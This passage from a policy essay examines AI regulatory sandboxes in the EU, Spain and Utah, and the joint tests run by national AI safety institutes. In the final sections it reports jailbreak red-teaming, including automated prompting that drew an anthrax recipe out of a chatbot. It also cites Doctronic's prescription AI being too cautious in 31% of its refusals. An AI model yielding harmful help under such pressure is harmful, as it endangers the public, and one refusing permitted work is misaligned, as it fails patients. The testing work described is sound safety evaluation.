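3. The company runs the test. The authority answers questions about how the rules apply, asks for changes and can suspend the test.
4. At the end a report records what the company did, what happened and what both sides learned. The company then launches the software, changes it or gives up.

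Supporters argue that this protects standards by making compliance cheaper and teaching the regulator how the technology works. EU legislators give both reasons in *Recital 139* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu). In the two-developer example, caution was worthwhile only if the average fine exceeded 1. If free advice saves a careful developer 0.4, an average fine above 0.6 is enough. The regulator's learning makes detection more likely, because an official who has gone through one company's risk assessment line by line will more easily spot a poor one elsewhere.

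Both benefits depend on someone enforcing the rules outside the sandbox. Without enforcement, even cheaper compliance costs more than ignoring the rules.

### The British record

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave, opened its sandbox in 2016 for fintechs, companies that use new technology to provide financial services. Other regulators quickly copied it, and by 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions.

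The FCA at first admitted firms in cohorts and later accepted them year-round. Applicants had to show that their product was a genuine innovation that would benefit consumers, and that they needed the sandbox and were ready to test. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the first two cohorts drew 146 applications. The FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those firms tested their products. New firms usually received a restricted authorisation, a licence that covered only the agreed test. The FCA could also explain how a rule applied or waive one of its own rules, but it could not set aside legislation.

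The safeguards depended on the product. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to refund customers if the money went missing, and qualified advisers checked automated financial advice. Every firm also needed a plan for its customers in case the test ended badly.

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) examines how entering the sandbox affected firms' funding. The FCA admitted firms in successive cohorts, so the researchers could compare changes in entrants' funding with the funding of firms that had not entered. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. For example, if 20 in 100 comparable firms would have raised capital in a given period, 30 in 100 entrants did. The effect was larger for small and young firms, which investors know least about. Entrants were also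 more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The researchers conclude that the sandbox gave investors better information and reduced firms' regulatory costs.

Because firms entered the sandbox at different times, this is much better evidence than a simple comparison of participants with other firms. The staggered entry accounts less well for when firms choose to apply, since a firm may do so just as it prepares to look for investors.

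Funding data are very weak evidence of safety. Investors care about a product's profits, and harm to customers may appear years later or never affect the firm's accounts. A lender with a misleading app could raise more money and survive longer because of the sandbox, and both would count as successes in this study. Investors may also have treated admission as the regulator's endorsement, and customers could make the same mistake.

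Direct evidence on consumer harm is limited. The FCA reported in 2017 that about 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first cohort were moving towards a wider launch. It also described the safeguards, but it did not compare customers' losses or complaints with those at similar firms outside the sandbox. A small test with guaranteed refunds should produce little harm anyway, so a more useful comparison would follow customers for several years after launch.

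Ross Buckley, Douglas Arner and colleagues argue in *Building FinTech Ecosystems* (2020) that much of the benefit credited to sandboxes comes from innovation hubs, where regulators answer firms' questions. If they are right, a government could make compliance cheaper for many more firms without running supervised tests. But it would lose the chance to watch the products in use, which is the part of a sandbox most relevant to safety.

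### The AI Act's version

Article 57 of the AI Act originally required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox by 2 August 2026, but the European Union's July amendments moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. Countries may share a sandbox. Companies do not have to take part, and the sandboxes are open to AI systems that are not high-risk (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *Testbed Europe*, 2026).

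The Act leaves almost all legal duties in place during a test:

| Subject | Position inside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| The AI Act's own rules | They still apply, but authorities impose no fines if the company keeps to its plan and follows their guidance in good faith |
| Other laws, such as data protection | They still apply, with the same protection from fines if the responsible authority helped to supervise and gave guidance |
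| Damage to third parties | The company remains fully liable |
| Personal data collected for another purpose | Article 59 lets companies reuse it for certain public-interest projects, under strict conditions |
| A serious risk that emerges in testing | The company must reduce it, and the authority can stop the test if that proves impossible |

The protection from fines comes from Article 57(12), whose text activeMind.legal reproduces. The law firm WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) describes the power to suspend testing, temporarily or permanently. A company inside a sandbox is therefore very likely to be caught if it breaks a rule, but the most it can lose through an honest mistake is the test. This arrangement is reasonable as long as the authority's advice is sound. If the advice is wrong and the company follows it, nobody pays a fine,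 and the people harmed have to sue.

The immunity currently gives providers of high-risk systems little benefit, because the duties they could breach start in December 2027 at the earliest.

The company leaves with written proof of what it did and an exit report from the authority, but neither is an approval. The Commission set the common rules for AI sandboxes on 10 November 2026 in Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, whose preamble appears on the Norwegian legal site Europalov (*KI-forordningen*, 2026). According to the preamble, leaving a sandbox gives no presumption of conformity, although authorities and outside assessors should take the report "positively" into account to speed up their own assessment. That caution is right, because a report on 500 applicants at two employers is weak evidence about a product that 50,000 employers might use. But it also makes sandboxes less attractive,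 since a provider gets the presumption for its quality management by following EN 18286 but not by spending a year with the regulator.

Small companies get priority and usually pay nothing, while authorities can charge others what the service costs. A product already on sale qualifies only if it has changed substantially, according to the Greek news site newmoney.

Companies can also test high-risk systems on the public outside a sandbox, under Article 60. They need an approved plan and, with an exception for law enforcement, the informed consent of participants, who can withdraw at any time. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. The July amendments opened this route, previously limited to the sensitive uses in Annex III, to AI in many regulated products. The new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for a further group that includes cars, trains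 and aircraft, if they first adopt a framework and notify the Commission. These frameworks can omit some Article 60 safeguards, including the requirement that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This omission is practical because nobody can reverse a car's failure to brake, but it leaves people with one less protection where a mistake could kill. These provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

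The amendments also allow, but do not require, the AI Office to open an EU-wide sandbox for the systems it supervises itself. These are mainly products built on a general-purpose model from the same company, as chatbots usually are, along with AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

The number of member states that already have a sandbox depends on what counts as one. Spain appears to be the only one to have taken a group of systems through a complete pilot on the Act's high-risk requirements. Data protection authorities in Denmark and Luxembourg have run sandboxes for AI projects, mainly to help with data protection law. No reliable total for the end of 2026 seems to exist, and few countries could have finished a project under common rules that are only weeks old. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies three difficulties that will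 affect the other member states: the authorities' capacity, coordination between them, and whether providers will want to take part.

### Eleven systems in Spain

Spain planned its pilot while the AI Act was still a proposal. Under a 2023 decree, participants were to try out the proposed requirements for high-risk AI systems, assess their own compliance and help the government write technical guides.

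Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2024), in *El ministerio … lanza la primera convocatoria del Sandbox de IA*, invited applications from 23 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. It received 44, according to El Derecho's *España concluye con éxito el primer 'sandbox' de inteligencia artificial de Europa*. On 3 April the ministry (2025) provisionally chose twelve systems. One came from Adevinta Jobs, a real version of the company in the example. The ministry says this software ranks applicants by how well their CVs match a vacancy, and that another of the twelve, a video surveillance system from Herta Security, uses facial recognition to identify several people at once in a crowd.

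The programme had three phases. Participants first received training and advice on their legal duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally checked them against the Act. A panel of independent experts advised the participants. The ministry announced in *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026) that eleven systems had finished and their developers had received diplomas in June 2026. The twelfth participant, Loradix, was still on the ministry's list in December 2025.

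The eleven covered medical devices, biometrics, employment, access to services, machinery and critical infrastructure. Two came from large companies (Airbus Operations and Adevinta Jobs), eight from smaller firms and start-ups, and one from a research foundation in Galicia.

The government published its own report on the pilot in October 2026. According to the Spanish news agency EFE, six areas demanded the most work:

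- risk management
- data governance
- human oversight
- technical documentation
- handling incidents
- monitoring a system after its sale

The EU had also published no harmonised standard on risk, data or oversight. The participants may have struggled because the duties are hard in themselves or because nobody had yet defined what was enough to meet them, and it isn't possible to tell which from eleven cases.

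The report's main conclusion is that companies' biggest problem is turning the law into internal procedures and working controls, rather than understanding it. A regulator's advice in a sandbox can clarify the law, but reorganising how a company collects data or reviews decisions costs the same however clear the law is, so advice can save only part of the cost of complying. The government concludes only that companies need templates, practical guides and specialist support.

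The government also found that the effort depended more on a system's complexity and maturity than on the organisation's size. With so few participants this is only weak evidence, but it casts some doubt on the EU's recent decision to simplify the quality management duty for companies according to their size. A start-up with a complex diagnostic tool may need more scrutiny than a large manufacturer with a simple sensor.

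The pilot's most useful product is probably its guides. By December 2025 the ministry had two introductory guides and thirteen technical ones, along with checklists for each duty (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025)). They are not binding, but they give companies something to work from until the European standards arrive. The pilot cost about €4.3 million, or some €390,000 for each system that finished. That is a lot to spend on helping eleven companies, but it is easier to justify if hundreds of others use the guides.

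The government concludes that sandboxes are a very effective way to reduce uncertainty about the law, but it has little basis for such a strong claim. The findings that EFE reports describe effort and organisation. They include no error rates before and after the changes, no count of systems that met every requirement and no comparison with similar companies outside the sandbox. To show that applicants are better protected, the government would need evidence such as Adevinta's software rejecting fewer good candidates after a year of supervision, not just a completed checklist on data governance.

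### EUSAiR and the Council's common principles

The EU has also tried sandboxes across borders. EUSAiR, a European project that ended with a meeting in Bologna on 30 October 2026, ran pilots with more than 85 developers and providers in fields from health and robotics to banking. Some were building AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The project linked teams in Bologna, Barcelona and Helsinki with the supercomputing centres there. The Italian site Key4biz reports that the Spanish and German supervisors and Luxembourg's data protection authority took part as observers, and stresses that these sandboxes neither exempt companies from rules nor certify their systems. The turnout shows that companies will take part when access is easy but, like the number of Spanish diplomas, it doesn't show whether any product became safer.

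On 4 December 2026 the member states adopted a Council recommendation on regulatory sandboxes for any kind of product. Under it, governments should set clear conditions for entry and liability, have procedures for ending tests that fail or could cause harm, and make cross-border tests possible (The Brussels Times). It also encourages joint guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes, which could have helped the Spanish pilot.

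The recommendation, which is not binding, accepts that a sandbox may include temporary exemptions from legal requirements. The AI Act's version protects companies from fines but leaves the requirements in force, so practice could become inconsistent if governments start to treat the two as the same. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, a comment on the Commission's September proposal for the recommendation, Divissenko (2026) argues that it goes beyond administrative coordination and calls it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Companies would welcome that, but it is a different aim from maintaining safety standards.

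### Volunteers, captured officials and unpublished lessons

Companies that volunteer for supervision are probably more careful than those that do not, and authorities then choose the most promising among them. In both Spain and Britain, a good record inside the sandbox may therefore reflect which companies got in rather than the effect of supervision. The Commission's common criteria make selection fairer but not random. A lottery among eligible applicants would help separate the two explanations. Spain had 44 applicants for twelve places, and if most were eligible, a lottery would have given it a comparison group of about 30 at almost no extra cost. The sample would still have been too small to detect anything except a large effect, but several countries could pool their results.

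A sandbox for eleven systems also leaves out nearly all the market. Its defenders reply that the lessons reach other companies through guides and better-informed officials. That is fair, but it means publishing the lessons matters more than running the tests.

Under Article 57(8) of the AI Act, an exit report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree, according to the text that Prighter reproduces. A company whose test went badly has good reason to refuse, so the public record will tend to contain the successes. The authorities must also publish annual reports on their sandboxes, which are meant to include lessons and, where relevant, proposals for changing the rules, but this is only a partial remedy. It would be better to publish every failure with the company's name removed, which protects trade secrets and still warns others. Spain's guides show that general lessons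 can be published without exposing anybody, although a passage at the front of its checklist manual, which the supervisor AESIA has put online, still describes the document as confidential.

Regulatory capture, in which officials adopt the interests of the companies they oversee, is harder to answer. A year of close cooperation makes it more likely. Participants in the Spanish pilot helped write the checklist manual with authorities that might later supervise them. The minister in charge, Óscar López, presented the sandbox partly as a way to make Spanish companies more competitive, and the Act lists competitiveness among a sandbox's aims. An official expected to promote competitiveness will find it difficult to tell a national champion that its product should not be sold.

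One safeguard is that data protection authorities must take part whenever a project uses personal data, and Spain's draft AI law would also bring in the bodies responsible for fundamental rights. Another is that the Commission's rules allow an independent body to evaluate the sandboxes. The simplest protection would be for an authority to keep staff who advise a company out of any later decision to investigate it. But investigators would then learn less from the sandbox, and that learning was half of the reason for having one.

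Competition between countries could add to the pressure. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some authorities will have more resources than others and that providers might choose the less stringent sandboxes. The Commission's answer is a single set of criteria and mutual recognition of results. Mutual recognition saves companies from repeating a test in every country, but it makes a report from a lenient authority more valuable. Exit reports carry no presumption of conformity, which limits the damage because a company that shops around gains only a faster assessment.

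Members of the public bear part of the risk of a live test, whether or not they benefit from the product. Consent works well for a job applicant who can choose an ordinary interview instead, but badly for facial recognition in a crowd, where nobody can ask everyone in advance. Liability is also a weak protection if the company is a start-up with few assets. The FCA's refund rule was better because firms had to commit to refunds before anything went wrong. AI sandboxes could ask for a similar commitment, for instance through compulsory insurance. Supervised tests still have an advantage over the usual alternative, in which the company launches the product and tests it on everybody without telling them.

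### No frontier developer so far

No frontier developer appears to have put one of its models through a regulatory sandbox. Spain's sandbox had eleven participants, none of them frontier developers. Google Cloud gave technical support to some of the projects there but had no system of its own in the sandbox. Britain's AI Live Testing, which the FCA opened in 2025, works with banks and other financial firms that use AI.

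The design of the EU scheme partly explains this. National sandboxes deal with AI systems, meaning finished products, while the code of practice and the AI Office cover the duties on the underlying models. The sandboxes also give small firms priority. A frontier developer can ask the Office questions about the Act without having to apply. The EU-wide sandbox would suit frontier developers best, since it would cover products such as ChatGPT that a company builds on its own model, but small and mid-sized companies would have priority there too.

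Speed is another obstacle. The Spanish pilot ran from April 2025 to June 2026, whereas OpenAI replaced the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra with a new model in less than two months. A 14-month supervised test would end after the company had stopped selling the model, and a developer that waited for the result would give its rivals more than a year to get ahead. Protection from fines would not make up for that delay. A sandbox for frontier models would have to finish in weeks, and it would slow a race only if every leading developer had to enter it.

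## Waivers of rules in Utah and the contest between jurisdictions

The European Union's sandboxes protect a company from fines but leave its legal duties in place. Since 2024, Utah has been able to go further by promising not to enforce a particular rule against a company for a limited time. In return, the company agrees to limits, reporting and audits. Companies usually join mainly for the waiver, because it lets them sell something that would otherwise be illegal.

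### How a Utah agreement works

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the Department of Commerce. The office runs a programme that the statute calls a learning laboratory and most people call the sandbox. Any company that uses AI in Utah, or wants to, may apply. According to the office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, applicants must show that they have the technical skill and money to run the test, that they can monitor and reduce its risks, and that its size and length match those risks. They must also show a benefit to consumers, though the statute asks only for "potential" substantial benefits that "may outweigh" the identified risks.

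The office can waive a rule only if the head of the agency that enforces it also signs, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For medical products this is usually the Division of Professional Licensing, which belongs to the same department as the office, so its signature is a less independent check than it may appear. Each agreement must state the limits of the test, the safeguards, the rule the state is relaxing, what the company must tell users and what it must report. Federal law and all other state laws still apply. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

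A test can last 12 months, and the office may extend it. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) raised the number of possible extensions from one to two, so since May 2026 a waiver can last three years instead of two. The amendments require every agreement to include disclosures to users and reporting for audits, but they deleted the office's duty to set benchmarks with participants and assess the outcomes. The office must still report its findings to legislators every year, but those findings will be of little use if nobody decided in advance what would count as success.

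### ElizaChat

The office signed its first agreement on 2 December 2024 with ElizaChat, a Utah company with an app that schools can offer to teenagers. Students use it to talk about relationships, emotions and personal goals. The app is not supposed to provide therapy, which requires a licence in Utah, but a chatbot that talks to unhappy teenagers may end up doing so.

The agreement addresses that risk in a limited way. According to Digital Policy Alert, the company has 30 days to correct the problem if the app accidentally holds a conversation reserved for licensed therapists. In return, ElizaChat has to protect students' data and pass severe cases to a trusted adult. The office's *ElizaChat* also lists parental consent, a phased introduction in school districts and regular safety reports.

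This seems a sensible use of a waiver. A company that faced punishment for one accidental conversation might not launch at all, or might hide its mistakes. Giving it 30 days to correct them gives it a reason to look for them. The office says the pilot examines how well the app identifies students at risk and how reliably it refers them to professionals, but its page on the pilot contains no results, so it is unknown whether the waiver worked.

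### Doctronic's prescription renewals

The agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant and a network of doctors, relaxes much more. It lets an AI system renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system cannot start a new medicine or change a dose. The list of permitted medicines originally had 191 entries and contains no controlled substances.

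All parties had signed by 24 October 2025, although the published contract is still headed *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The Division of Professional Licensing promises not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also relaxes parts of Utah's telehealth law, including a duty to create medical records and make them available to patients. The agreement also protects doctors whose names appear on the renewals, if they rely on the AI and do not deal with the patient directly.

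The company must tell users that they are dealing with AI and how to complain. It sends the office monthly figures on approvals, refusals and how often doctors agreed with its decisions, and must report any harm to a patient that it learns of. If Doctronic breaks these terms and cannot offer an adequate plan to fix the problem, it loses the waiver and the division can pursue the usual penalties. Patients keep every right to sue, and the office says its prescribing agreements require the company to have malpractice insurance that covers AI or hold an equivalent reserve. Doctronic may not advertise its participation without permission, which makes patients less likely to mistake the waiver for an endorsement.

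Supervision was to loosen in three phases. Under the original contract, as Healthesystems describes it, doctors would review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reached a pharmacy, the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then only samples. This was a weak basis for removing the doctor. If doctors checked 250 renewals and found no dangerous one, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the standard rule of dividing three by the sample size. A problem with one type of medicine could also go unnoticed in a mixed group. The office later tightened the contract, which now requires 250 renewals for each group of medicines before that group can advance. It also removed two medicines from the list.

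Doctronic's first five months of results appeared in May 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review them agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it was too cautious in 31% of cases.

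Out of 100 requests, the AI would approve 72. The first doctor would agree with about 66 of these approvals, and both doctors would disagree with about two. Doctors would allow about nine of the 28 requests the AI would decline.

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favour because second doctors saw only the disputed cases, so their opinions could raise the score but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on what the AI had collected, so they might have missed an important fact that it failed to ask about. In May the office examined whether the pilot should depend on access to patients' existing health records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026)), and it has started an independent review of the results. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would help patients it refuses unnecessarily,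 but it would probably also let through more renewals that neither doctor would approve.

About three months after the launch, the office wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office considered harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most measures of them to later phases.

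The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on 20 April to complain that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which urged the state to suspend the pilot. The office had consulted the relevant agency, as the statute required, but the doctors best placed to spot a clinical problem had no say until the product was in use. The state did not suspend the pilot. The board and the office have since formed a joint working group, which now comments on proposals before approval.

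Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the office announced three more medical pilots in October 2026. One of them lets Nolla Health's system diagnose mild to moderate acne and start treatment, which is riskier than renewing a prescription and comes with stricter conditions. Two independent doctors check every prescription at first, and their agreement with the AI has to reach 95% before supervision loosens. If a patient has a severe reaction, the whole system returns to full review by doctors. Outside evaluators will also assess future proposals.

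### What the office changed in Utah law

The office has influenced legislation, though its pilots contributed little to this. In its 2024 survey of licensed professionals, about 5% of Utah's therapists reported that AI had harmed a client (*2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024)). The office proposed banning the sale of clients' data, requiring clear disclosure, limiting marketing and giving careful developers a legal safe harbour. In 2025 the legislature passed H.B. 452, which the office supported. The law limits what mental health chatbots may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are not human before a user's first session, after a gap of seven days and whenever a user asks (Utah Legislature (2025)).

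ElizaChat signed only weeks before the 2025 session began, so its pilot could hardly have supplied the evidence for this law. The office's list of laws it has supported includes none on prescription renewals. So far, ordinary policy research has changed Utah's rules more than waivers have, with much less risk to the public.

### Four other offers

Other governments have adopted or proposed their own waivers. Texas included a waiver scheme in its 2025 AI law. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would allow waivers of federal rules, and the British government has proposed an "AI Growth Lab" across several industries. Dubai's scheme is the newest, and Entrepreneur Middle East's *Dubai Future Foundation Launches AI Sandbox to Help Companies Bring AI Solutions* gives its terms.

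| Scheme | Length of a test | Rules it can relax | Safeguards | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Up to 36 months, or longer for good cause | State licensing and other state rules, but not the AI law's own bans | A plan for reducing harm, and quarterly reports | In force since January 2026 |
| SANDBOX Act | Two years, renewable to a total of ten | Federal regulations | A plan for reducing harm, and incident reports | Bill from September 2025, which lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it |
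| UK AI Growth Lab | Limited, with no length fixed | Rules in chosen industries, but not consumer protection, safety, basic rights, workers' rights or intellectual property | A licence, supervision, and power to stop a test | Consultation closed in January 2026, and wide waivers would need legislation |
| Dubai AI Sandbox | Not stated at the launch | Case by case, if the responsible authority agrees | Not set out at the launch | Applications open until 18 December 2026 |

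The British proposal is the most careful on paper, because it lists the protections that no company can negotiate away. The Cruz bill is the loosest, because it would let a company keep its waiver for ten years, by which time the exemption would have become the normal rule. The White House's science office could also overrule a regulator that refused a request, whereas in Utah the regulator's refusal is final.

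### Do waivers start the race they are meant to study?

In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2019), the legal scholar Hilary Allen raised the worry that regulators trying to attract financial technology firms may offer them weaker consumer protection. Other regulators then have a reason to match the offer.

Suppose two states have ten AI companies each, and every company is worth 1 to its state. A generous waiver would attract three companies from the other state but cause 2 in additional harm to the state's own residents. If neither state offers the waiver, each has 10. If only one offers it, that state gets 11 and the other gets 7. If both offer it, no company moves and each gets 8. The states therefore face the same dilemma as the two developers.

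There are some signs that states are bidding for AI companies. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company chose Utah partly because it was tech-friendly and had the "most mature AI sandbox". His colleague, who pointed to similar programmes in Texas and Wyoming, said that Doctronic had talked to regulators in Arizona. Utah extended its maximum waiver to three years soon after Texas had adopted the same length as its starting point. Texas may not have been the reason, but a company comparing the two states would notice the longer waiver.

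Utah's agreements differ from the Delaware example because the people they put at risk live in Utah. Doctronic already had doctors in all 50 states and did not need to move. The waiver gave it access to patients in Utah, and if the AI renews the wrong prescription, a Utah resident is harmed. Utah's officials therefore have a reason to be careful, and angry patients and doctors can complain to them. By contrast, shareholders all over the country bore the cost of Delaware's looser company law. Frontier models are closer to the Delaware case, because if a state waived a rule on testing models for help with biological weapons, the victims could be anywhere.

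Defenders of waivers reply that states are laboratories. Justice Louis Brandeis made the classic case for this idea in a 1932 dissent, arguing that one state could try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. Utah fits the idea fairly well, because it publishes its agreements and its arguments with the medical board took place largely in public. But an experiment protects other states only if they wait for the result, and Doctronic was already talking to Arizona during the first phase. The experiment also needs a comparison group. Utah could follow patients who renewed through their usual doctor over the same months and count missed doses and bad reactions in both groups. Without that, other states will learn only that the product ran for a year without a reported disaster.

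I think waivers of safety rules create a real danger of a race to the bottom, while narrow relief like ElizaChat's 30 days creates a small one. The most important factor is whether the state replaces the rule with a condition that does the same job. Having two doctors check every acne prescription is a fair substitute for requiring a doctor to prescribe. Checking a sample after 1,250 patients is a much weaker substitute.

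### Washington against the states

The federal government could end competition between states by setting one rule for all of them. So far it has mostly tried to remove the states' rules without supplying its own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The bill exempted laws that remove legal obstacles to AI, so it would have left Utah's waivers in place but probably blocked its disclosure rules for chatbots. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

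President Trump returned to the idea in December 2025 with an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. It asked for a proposal to Congress for a single national framework that would spare state laws on some subjects, such as child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant may discourage a legislature from passing one.

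Congress appears to have passed no general override of state AI laws before the elections of 3 November 2026. The outgoing Congress sits until 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and supporters of an override would have to start again in the new Congress. State AI laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws have a fair point that a small company cannot easily afford to follow 50 different sets of rules. A national law with real safety duties would meet that objection and also stop states from undercutting one another. An override without such duties would weaken protections in every state at once and threaten stricter state experiments such as California's law on private verifiers.

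## The international network of AI safety institutes

Countries can undercut one another on AI safety more easily when nobody can compare what their officials accept as safe. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops ways to measure their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the Bletchley summit. A year later, nine countries and the European Union linked theirs in a network, partly so that testing a model in London and in Singapore would give the same result.

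The British institute is the best documented. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four of its experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute passes its findings to the companies, which try to fix the fault and report back. It says it has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing.

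An institute like this raises p, the probability of detection in the two-developer example, but does not increase the fine. The British institute cannot block a release, and developers give it access voluntarily. Funding is also uneven. Britain has committed £360 million to its institute, which has roughly 100 staff, while the American institute will receive about $10 million this year.

### From safety to measurement

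In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to connect their AI safety institutes. The Atlantic Council's *Advancing AI safety requires international collaboration. Here's what should happen next* gives the practical reasons. Governments did not agree on what made a model "frontier" or what counted as red-teaming, and few could afford the experts and datasets needed for testing. Competition is another reason, because if two institutes score the same model differently, its developer can quote the more favourable score.

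The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has a similar institute but is not a member. India announced an institute in January 2025 and was still advertising for a director in May 2026. The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* warns that the country could end up following standards it cannot test.

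Within about a year, the network and its British and American members had dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks instead of bias. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose duties include guarding American companies against burdensome foreign rules. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a British government release. In 2026 the US standards agency NIST also dropped "Safety Institute" from the name of its consortium of more than 280 organisations and added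 AI adoption and innovation to its work, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports.

The British institute's red team still looks for the same dangers, so a new name doesn't prove an institute has lost interest in them. The narrower purpose may also have kept the United States in the network, since NIST still publishes the network's conclusions (NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*). But measurements only show a government how capable or well protected a model is. The network has no mandate to decide what level is too dangerous, so somebody else has to.

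### The three joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024. They all gave the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the same public exams, and compared the results. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the scores:

| Exam | United States | United Kingdom | Singapore |
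|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (% correct) | 96.4 | 94.8 | 89.9, later 96.2 |
| Reading comprehension (score out of 100) | 82.7 | 73.3 | 77.5 |

In mathematics, the gap came from the testers' software. The institutes had set different limits on how long an answer could be, and their programs extracted the final number from the model's text in different ways. After they read one another's code and logs, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

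The reading comprehension scores differed because the American team chose to let the model reason before it answered and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the British and Singaporean teams used basic ones. Both approaches are reasonable, since a basic prompt shows roughly what a casual user gets and an optimised one shows what a determined user could get. But if the exam measured a dangerous skill, and a rule required extra safeguards above a score of 80, the same model would need those safeguards in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore.

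The second exercise, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) dates to February 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Singapore gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, including French and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. Another AI model judged the answers, and then people who knew the language checked them.

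On average, human checkers found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. The models usually performed slightly worse in other languages than in English, and they were most vulnerable to jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts safely.

The AI judge disagreed with the human checkers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones. The average gap between the two models was only about 11 points, so an institute that relied on the AI judge might have ranked them wrongly in those languages. The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about testing its DNA. The judge accepted the answer because it contained a warning, but the human checker rejected it because the details would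 have helped the user.

People also disagreed for reasons that better software cannot fix. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts stopped making sense as tests of misuse. Each language had only a few checkers, and most results came from a single run.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands, one of which, led by Singapore, covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. In their best languages, one model reached a safe outcome in about 57% of tasks and the other in about 35%, compared with up to 99% in the earlier exercise's conversation tests. The tasks and models differed, so this is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.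 AI judges disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient.

Britain led the other strand, in which three institutes tested two open models on hacking exercises, changing one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text a model could use, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), hardly helped. More randomness in the answers made one model perform worse and left the other about the same. The models also ran into faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so testers might have judged them less dangerous than they were.

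### What the tests changed

The joint tests do not appear to have changed any release, law or published standard. Their design made such changes unlikely, because the institutes named only models that were already public, anonymised the results of the second and third exercises, and said their aim was to improve methods. The American institute helped lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the second or third, although most frontier developers are American.

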